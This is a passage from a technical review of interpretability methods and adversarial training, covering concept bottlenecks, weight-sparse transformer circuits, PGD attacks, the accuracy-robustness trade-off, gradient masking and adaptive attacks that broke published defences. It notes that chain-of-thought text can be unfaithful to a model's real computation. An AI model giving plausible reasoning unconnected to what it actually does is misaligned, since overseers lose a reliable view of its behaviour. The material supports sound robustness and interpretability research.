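Here k is a sum of vectors for named concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, u is a sum of features that the network learned without names, and ε is the remainder. The score for each candidate word is a linear function of h, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. Guide Labs reports that k and u together supply about 88 percent of the total size of these contributions. That figure includes the unnamed features, so the share of a prediction that a person can read is smaller. The company tried removing ε but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

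Madsen and colleagues say the design lowers performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. They trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of training compute. They also report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar open models, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That gap reflects both the concepts and the smaller amount of training, so the concepts alone may lower performance by less. The smallest scaling runs are also hard to interpret, because the concept module made up about 89 percent of a network with 10 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest models and exaggerates how fast the design improves with scale.

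Editing the concepts has worked poorly in at least one test. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B short patient cases written by a physician, 132 of which described a dangerous situation. The model missed 85 of them. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 cases it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, so they may be a poor fit for triage.

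### Removing most of the connections

Instead of naming features in advance, researchers can simplify a network's wiring and see which features emerge, but constraining only one part of the network may not be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes an earlier method called SoLU that makes neurons compete, so that one strong neuron suppresses the others. More neurons came to stand for a single concept, but the suppressed ones still carried a mixture of information at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified it again. Much as in a leaky concept bottleneck, small values preserved information that the constraint was meant to remove.

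In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a constraint to the whole network. They used transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which its layers repeatedly read and update. Neurons combine numbers within one token's list, and attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each position in the list is called a channel, and each connection has a weight that sets its strength. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel. A single neuron then tends to take part in many unrelated computations, possibly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and the features overlap.

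Gao and colleagues made their transformers sparse during training:

1. A normal training step updates all the weights.
2. In every weight matrix, the algorithm keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share of weights it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains.

The team trained small models only on Python code. To test how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to choose whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. Another requires keeping track of whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text.

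For each task, the team searched for the smallest part of the network that could perform it, which they call a circuit. They attached an on-off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel and every point where a layer reads or writes a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value. They then used an optimiser to search for the fewest nodes that could reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent.

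The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits the same search found in a dense model with equal loss on ordinary code. When the team switched off only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow in full. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

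1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, two neurons in an early layer respond. One is positive for both kinds of mark and so detects that a quotation has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the point where the quotation should end, an attention head compares a fixed number, its query, with the detector's value at every earlier token. The match is strongest at the opening mark, so the head takes most of its information from there.
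3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that token. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value makes it output a single one.

The head selects by taking a weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose the query and the detector give a match of 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its match. The opening mark therefore receives a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98 percent, and the head copies almost entirely that token's value.

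The team chose three circuits that looked simple, and a researcher needed about a day to work out each one. The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. In a circuit that counts brackets, the corresponding channels have 283 connections, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217. They doubted that anyone could trace the bracket-counting circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

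### A flaw that the circuit revealed

The bracket circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with "]" or, if the list sits inside another list, with "]]". One channel marks each opening bracket. An attention head averages that mark over all the tokens so far to estimate the nesting depth. If a second head finds that the average is above a threshold, the model writes "]]".

Averaging is a poor way to count. In a simplified example with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2 and a flat list with 1 in 10 averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05 and the model closes it as though it were flat. The model can also mistake a flat list for a nested one. If a comment before the flat list contains 3 unmatched opening brackets and the whole text has 20 tokens, the average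 is 4/20, or 0.2, and the model writes "]]".

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit, and both occurred in the complete model. The inputs that caused them aren't small changes within an attack budget, but they show how a faithful explanation can help someone find inputs that break a model. The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar capability, so a readable model can share weaknesses with opaque ones, though the sparse model was easier to diagnose here.

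### What the readability costs

Gao and colleagues measured capability by the model's loss on ordinary code, and readability by the average number of connections in its circuits. In a network of fixed size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both measures. A larger network can spread the same number of connections over more neurons, which leaves fewer to explain at each neuron.

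A developer can therefore regain lost capability by making the model bigger, but only up to a point, because the team had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training didn't solve the problem either, since it improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of equal capability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units, and a matrix with a few scattered nonzero weights doesn't form solid blocks. Training gains little from the zeros in any case, because the optimiser still computes an update for every weight. Gao, the lead researcher, calls this inefficiency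 a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and describes having to train special models as a drawback the team accepted in return for clean circuits.

The computing for a model made readable this way costs at least 100 times as much as for an equally capable dense model. On a fixed budget, the readable model is roughly as capable as a dense one trained with 1 percent of the money or less. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody could feasibly train a frontier model this way. They propose building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuits in stronger models.

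### Follow-up studies in 2026

The small circuits are useful only if they match what the complete network does. Freezing a node at its average is a fairly lenient test, because a search for the smallest sufficient circuit may find a shortcut that the complete network doesn't use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant values with values from other inputs and swap values that the explanation treats as equivalent. Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) reproduced their main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations.

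In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem of choosing a circuit by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The weight counted as interpretable only if the rule reliably accounted for its effect on ten new batches of text.

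| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same collection of stories. The share of weights with a short description that held up on new text rose about sixfold with sparsity, but even in the best model it was only 15 percent of the surviving weights. Among weights with a large effect on the sparse models' predictions, it was about a quarter.

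Several groups are looking for ways to interpret dense models without the drawbacks of sparse training. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits the weights of an existing dense model into sparse factors, which avoids training a replacement network. Barez and colleagues describe methods that fine-tune a trained language model until each attention head draws on only a few tokens, while performance stays close to the original.

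Researchers often analyse dense models with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary neurons of language models give an equally sparse description, and they used those neurons to trace circuits directly. If this holds widely, dense models may already have part of the readability that Gao and colleagues gained by using extra computing. But sparsity alone doesn't make each neuron's role easy to describe, as the dense models' low scores in the table suggest.

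### Reasoning written out in text

Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. People can read these steps without a concept module or sparse weights, so this seems a much easier way to make a model readable. Madsen and colleagues object that the text may be unfaithful, giving a plausible reason that has no connection to the computation behind the answer.

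Keeping the text readable could still make a model less capable, for example if it would perform better with notes that people can't follow. None of the studies above measured this loss, so there is no figure to compare with the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation that sparse weights require.

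## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training also has a price, which developers pay in both accuracy and computing. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make a network's loss small on the training images as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead looked for parameters that keep the loss small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

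min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L for its loss on an image x with label y. The developer chooses θ to minimize the inner maximum, which is the highest loss an attack within the budget can cause. If this loss stayed close to zero, no such attack would succeed.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs, because its aim is to raise the loss. For colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2:

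1. Change every pixel by a random amount of up to 8.
2. Run the network forward on the changed image, then backward to find how the loss depends on each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than 8 away from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven rounds, then update the parameters using the final image and its original label.

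A pixel with an original value of 100 can therefore move between 92 and 108. If it starts at 95 and the loss keeps rising with its value, it goes to 97, 99 and so on, until the projection stops it at 108 in the seventh round.

PGD could miss the altered image with the highest loss. To check, the team restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better. The test doesn't rule out rare points with much higher loss.

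The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. With ordinary training, the network had a clean accuracy of 95.2 percent. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3 percent and gave a robust accuracy of 45.8 percent against a 20-step PGD attack and 56.1 percent against a one-step attack.

### The computing cost

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the parameter update, so training with seven attack steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) puts the figure for ten steps at about nine times. Counting passes would give eleven, but an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights, which probably explains the difference.

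Researchers have found several ways to avoid most of this extra computation. One method, called Free, uses each backward pass both to change the image and to update the weights. Fast takes a single large step from a random starting point. YOPO ("you only propagate once") runs most of the attack through the network's first layer alone. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of attacks. When those attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 41.5 percent for Free, 43.2 percent for Fast and 44.8 percent for YOPO. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 44.0 percent, so the faster methods lose little robustness at this attack size.

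One-step training can fail completely at larger budgets. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the simplest version gave 90.8 percent clean and 74.7 percent robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. At 12/255, clean accuracy was still 80.2 percent, but robust accuracy was zero. The network had learned to withstand the one-step attack but not stronger ones. A developer who checked only clean accuracy, or tested with the same one-step attack, would have missed the failure.

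### A case where accuracy and robustness must conflict

Adversarial training can raise accuracy on unaltered images when training data is scarce, because the attacked images serve as extra training examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found this gain on handwritten digits in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), but it became a loss as they added training data. They then constructed a simple problem in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

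Every input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is barely better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it has the right sign 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on this average and give little weight to the strong feature.

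An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from one bell curve to the other, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9 percent of the time. A shift of 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature, which is always close to +1 or −1. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. The strong feature is wrong in about 5 of every 100 ordinary inputs, and in those the weak features contradict it. The weak features also contradict it in the roughly 95 of every 100 attacked inputs where it is right, because the attack has reversed them. The classifier can't distinguish these two cases, since the feature values follow the same distribution in both. It has to follow the strong feature to get the attacked inputs right, and whenever it does so on one of the 5 ordinary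 inputs, it makes a mistake.

A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can afford only 1 mistake in 100. It can therefore side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, and gets at most a fifth of the 95 attacked inputs right, or 19. In general, if e is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong, then

robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96 percent clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76 percent. At 95 percent clean accuracy, the limit rises to 95 percent. More data would not change these limits, since they apply even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the two bell curves.

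### Robust and non-robust features

The weak features in this example are invented, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real photographs contain similar ones. The paper calls a feature non-robust if it is highly predictive but a small change to the input can reverse it. A robust feature still predicts the label under attack.

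To test the idea, researchers slightly changed each photograph until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the true one. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary photographs well, so the small changes must have carried real information about the chosen labels. In another experiment, the researchers made pictures that kept mainly the robust features. A network trained on these pictures was somewhat robust, even without adversarial training.

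If this explanation is right, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy because it stops the network from using helpful information. But it may not be the whole explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and questions whether they can. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. Removing such a blind spot shouldn't reduce clean accuracy, so the size of the unavoidable loss depends on how many adversarial examples are of each type.

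### Whether real images force the trade-off

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues requires overlapping classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes of real images overlap in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. After the team removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the classes in three other image datasets were also at least three times the budget apart.

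They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and an attack can move an image by at most r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An attacked image is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so the attack can't make another class the closest. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods, not the images.

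However, constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing every image that each class could contain, and a developer has only a sample. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple algorithm learns to classify ordinary inputs perfectly, but the available data isn't enough to learn the robust classifier.

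The experiments by Yang and colleagues also point to a shortage of data. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93 percent of its training images under attack, but only 44 percent of new ones. Its clean accuracy was 99.8 percent on training images and 83.5 percent on new ones. The network had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on its training images, but it did not generalize well to new ones. Longer training can make the problem worse. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, an effect known as robust overfitting.

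### Better objectives, more data and more computing

TRADES, a method from 2019, lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the network's set of predicted probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two such sets differ. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second penalises the network if an attack changes its prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, uses the recommended β of 6 for TRADES on CIFAR-10.

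A larger β doesn't always make a model more robust. On a set of larger photographs, Yang and colleagues found that raising β from 1 to 3 reduced clean accuracy from 92.3 to 90.8 percent and raised robust accuracy from 79.9 to 82.3 percent. Raising it to 6 reduced clean accuracy by almost 2 more points without improving robust accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, improved both. With dropout, TRADES with a β of 3 gained 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

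More data helped much more. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs in 2019, and later teams generated tens or hundreds of millions of artificial ones. RobustBench shows the progress on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
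| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |

The model by Bartoldson and colleagues still leads. It used 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ operations, a huge amount for images of this size. The team predicted from hundreds of smaller training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, however much computing was used. Matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed.

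People also seem to level off at about 90 percent. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their model got wrong. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy across all the attacked images comes to 90.5 percent. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a clear picture of something else. Without those 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5 percent.

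This complicates the argument by Yang and colleagues. Two photographs in the collection may be far apart, but an attacker can apparently still alter a picture of a horse, within the budget, until people no longer see a horse, and a classifier would still have to answer "horse" to get a perfect score.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained Pythia language models of several sizes to detect spam while an attack searched for tokens that would fool them. The target was to reduce the attack's success rate to 10 percent while keeping clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. Larger models reached it with less defence computing relative to the computing used in their original training. That is encouraging for large models, although the total computing needed for defence can still rise with size. When trained against a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

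### What robust models still give up

On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary model in the table. This comparison favors the robust model, because the ordinary model is a smaller network and was trained without artificial images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched each of the 186 robust models on RobustBench with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. It also compared the ten most robust models on each test with the most accurate ordinary model trained without extra data.

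| Images and budget | Average loss against a matched network, all robust models | Average loss against the best ordinary model, ten most robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 7.6 points | 5.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget of 4/255 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 17.5 points | 21.2 points |

ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-100 has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, so a network sees only a tenth as many examples of each. The much larger loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 is consistent with the view that robust training lacks enough data. The matched figures are rough because about half the models use a design for which nobody has published a result with ordinary training, so Bunzel had to use a related design for the comparison. When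 only exact matches are counted, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points.

The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may understate what is possible now. But there is little sign that the trade-off has disappeared, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls it "hard to handle".

Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by running two networks. One RobustBench entry combines an ordinary network with a robust one and reaches 95.2 percent clean and 69.7 percent robust accuracy, but both networks must run on every image. Developers can also give more weight to clean images and small attacks in training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained a single network on a mixture of attack budgets. Its clean accuracy was 94.2 percent, and its robust accuracy was 82.6 percent at a budget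 of 2/255 and 48.3 percent at 8/255. A developer who expects only very small changes to images therefore has to give up much less accuracy.

### How to test a defence

All these robust accuracies were measured with attacks, so they are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. A proof can give a lower limit, but provably robust models have lost much of their clean accuracy. One on RobustBench has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 32.2 percent and a clean accuracy of only 44.7 percent.

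RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that works without gradients. Running the same test on every model makes the results comparable, but a defence can pass the test without being robust. The usual reason is gradient masking, where the defence hides the gradient that an attack needs but leaves the model vulnerable.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before the image enters the network. Rounding usually removes a very small change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels over a rounding threshold and change the predicted label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find such a change by computing gradients as though the rounding weren't there. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

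*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some broke the gradient, as rounding does, some made it random, and others made it vanish or explode. The paper also lists warning signs of masking, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can have none of these signs and still rely on masking.

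Masking can also distort small differences at the top of the leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024) presents a way to make a finished model more robust "without compromising clean accuracy", by blocking small variations in the network's internal features. When its developers applied it to the model by Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.7 to 75.3 percent. But blocking small variations also flattens the gradient. An attack that worked around this lowered the figure to 73.1 percent, slightly below the original model's score. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, so the original stays in first place.

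Sometimes almost nothing is left. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere adds noise to several copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. It needs no adversarial training, and under AutoAttack it had a robust accuracy of 62 percent on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, took it apart in stages, using 100 test images:

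- An ordinary PGD attack with 500 steps reduced robust accuracy to 54 percent.
- The team then attacked a copy of the model that combined its predictions by simple averaging, and used the resulting images against the real model. This left 33 percent.
- Averaging the gradient over many runs, to cancel out the random noise, left 28 percent.
- More steps and a different loss function left 11 percent.

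Attacks need checking too. The first version of the team's own attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, and the team had to correct its results.

The defence had looked credible partly because people could interpret its gradients. When an attack altered a blank image to get it classified as "cat", recognisable cat-like shapes appeared, as they do with many adversarially trained models.

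## Why adversarially trained models have clearer gradients

That defence had recognisable shapes in its gradients without being robust, but networks that are robust usually have them too. For a photograph of a dog, a map of an ordinary classifier's input gradient looks like static, while an adversarially trained classifier's map traces the dog. Tsipras and colleagues pointed this out in the paper with their example of strong and weak features. They called it an unexpected benefit, because adversarial training rewards correct answers under attack regardless of what the gradient looks like.

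The difference is easiest to see when an attack follows the gradient far beyond the usual budget. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 32/255. The attack covered the photographs in random noise when used on an ordinary network, but on adversarially trained networks it turned a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car.

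A gradient can be clear because it resembles the picture, points towards other natural pictures, or is close to zero at all but a few pixels. Researchers have explained each property separately, and a gradient can have all three without being faithful.

### Resemblance to the picture

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start with a linear classifier for two classes. Its score for a picture x is w · x, where w is the list of weights and therefore also the input gradient. The smallest change that flips the answer, measured in the L2 norm, is the distance from x to the decision boundary:

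ρ(x) = |w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ × |cos δ|

Here δ is the angle between the picture and the weights, treated as arrows in a space with one dimension per pixel. The same expression measures how closely the gradient resembles the picture, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. For this classifier, robustness and alignment are therefore equal.

For a picture of two pixels with values 3 and 4, a classifier with weights of 4 and −2 gives a score of 12 − 8 = 4, and the distance to the decision boundary is 4/√20, or about 0.9. A classifier with weights of 3 and 4, which match the picture exactly, gives a score of 25, and the distance is 25/5 = 5. Both classifiers assign the picture to the same class, but an attacker has to change it more than five times as much to fool the second one.

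Neural networks follow this rule only loosely. Most of them use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network is linear in a small region around each picture, where its score for a class is

s(x) = g · x + c

with g the input gradient and c the combined effect of the constants, or biases, that training adds inside the network. A large c can keep a picture far from the boundary even if the gradient looks nothing like it. When there are many classes, the nearest boundary also depends on the difference between two classes' gradients, whereas a saliency map normally shows the gradient for the winning class alone. And an attack may leave the linear region before it reaches the boundary.

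Etmann and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks with different penalties on large gradients, which made them robust to different degrees. On both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the median alignment rose with the median robustness, although it levelled off for the most robust digit models. Across individual images, alignment and robustness were strongly correlated for digits but not visibly correlated for ImageNet. The formula therefore helps explain why robust networks have clearer gradients on average, but it can't predict which photographs will have a clear map.

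Alignment is also a questionable measure of how well a gradient explains a network's answer. A gradient that reproduced the picture would get the highest possible alignment, whatever the network had based its answer on. Black pixels with a value of zero add nothing to g · x. If a network recognises a 3 partly by the empty space where an 8 would have a stroke, a gradient that marks this space gets a lower alignment, because marking it makes the gradient longer without changing g · x.

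### Directions that lead to natural pictures

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. The small fraction that look like natural images form what researchers call the image manifold. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) proposes that adversarial training keeps gradients close to this manifold, so that a step along the gradient leads to something a person can recognise.

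They tested this on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. For each collection, they trained a generative network to compress images and rebuild them. This kind of network rebuilds natural images well and other images badly, so the difference between an image and its rebuilt version roughly measures the image's distance from the manifold. Adversarial examples made with the gradients of adversarially trained networks were closer to the manifold than those made with ordinary networks' gradients. The stronger the attack used in training, the closer the examples were.

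Kim and colleagues only conjecture why adversarially trained models have clearer gradients. Suppose one corner pixel has almost the same value in every training photograph but is slightly brighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs. An ordinary network can put a large weight on that pixel, which tilts the decision boundary. An attacker then needs to change little else, and the altered image doesn't look like a natural photograph. Adversarial training penalizes such a weight, so the boundary straightens and an attacker has to change the features that differ substantially between cats and dogs. The researchers saw the boundary straighten in a two-dimensional toy problem.

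Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea more exact. They split the gradient into a part that runs along the manifold and a part that points away from it. For very small random noise, they proved that

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² = (effect of off-manifold noise) / (effect of all noise)

where each effect is the average squared change in the network's output. If the gradient has a length of 3 along the manifold and 4 away from it, the off-manifold share is 16/25, or 64 percent. If training reduces the 4 to 1 and leaves the 3 alone, the share falls to 10 percent.

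The network in the example is just as sensitive as before to changes that turn one natural picture into another, which weakens the link between adversarial robustness and clear gradients. By this account, a clear gradient requires only that the network respond less to unnatural changes than to natural ones.

Srinivas and colleagues also suggest why robust training produces this pattern. A classifier has to respond to differences between natural pictures to tell the classes apart, but responding to unnatural changes doesn't help it on the training data. A penalty on all sensitivity should therefore remove the useless kind first. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with several robust training methods, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell as the penalty grew. Sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant until the penalty became very strong, when it fell too and accuracy dropped steeply.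 They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must work this way.

### Why the maps are sparse

In the linear example in the first section, an L∞ attack lowered the score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such an attack therefore works like a penalty on that sum, which favours a few large weights over many small ones. A gradient with a single entry of 1 and a gradient with a hundred entries of 0.1 both have an L2 length of 1, but their absolute sums are 1 and 10, so the penalty on the second is ten times as large.

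Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this argument from linear models to simple neural networks. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and separates two classes.
- Inputs can occur anywhere in a bounded region, without gaps, and the density of each class varies smoothly enough to have no jumps.
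- The loss can't change abruptly as the score changes, and a network that gives the same confident answer to everything does clearly worse than the best one.
- Some function that such networks can approximate with limited weights achieves the lowest possible expected loss.
- The numbers of training examples and neurons grow without limit. Meanwhile the attack budget and the weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights, shrink to zero at the same rate and not too fast.
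- Training finds the best parameters, or comes close enough.

Under these conditions, a sequence of trained networks has a subsequence that approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, it approaches one that minimises

average over inputs of Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| + α × complexity

where complexity measures the size of the weights needed to build the function f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack budget. The first term is the penalty on absolute gradients from the linear case, now averaged over the data.

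In this limit, the attack only affects the choice among classifiers that tie for the lowest loss, so the sparser gradient doesn't reduce accuracy. If only one classifier achieves the lowest loss, the networks approach that one, whether its gradients are sparse or not. In Lunk and colleagues' illustration, the data don't determine the best boundary within a strip. Ordinary training produces a wavy boundary there, while adversarial training produces one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on a single feature.

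The assumption that inputs fill a region without gaps also conflicts with the work of Kim and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues, which relies on natural images occupying only a thin slice of the space of possible images. The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard version only for particular loss functions, and it doesn't cover deep networks.

Experiments on deeper networks were consistent with the theorem. Lunk and colleagues found that training with a larger L∞ budget gave networks sparser gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training against L2 attacks did not increase sparsity, nor did stronger weight decay. Kim and colleagues had noticed a similar difference by eye. Networks trained against L∞ attacks had very sparse but broken-up gradients, while L2 training made gradients smoother and less sparse. Since L2 training also gives clearer gradients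 than ordinary training, sparsity can explain only part of the effect.

### Testing whether clear maps are faithful

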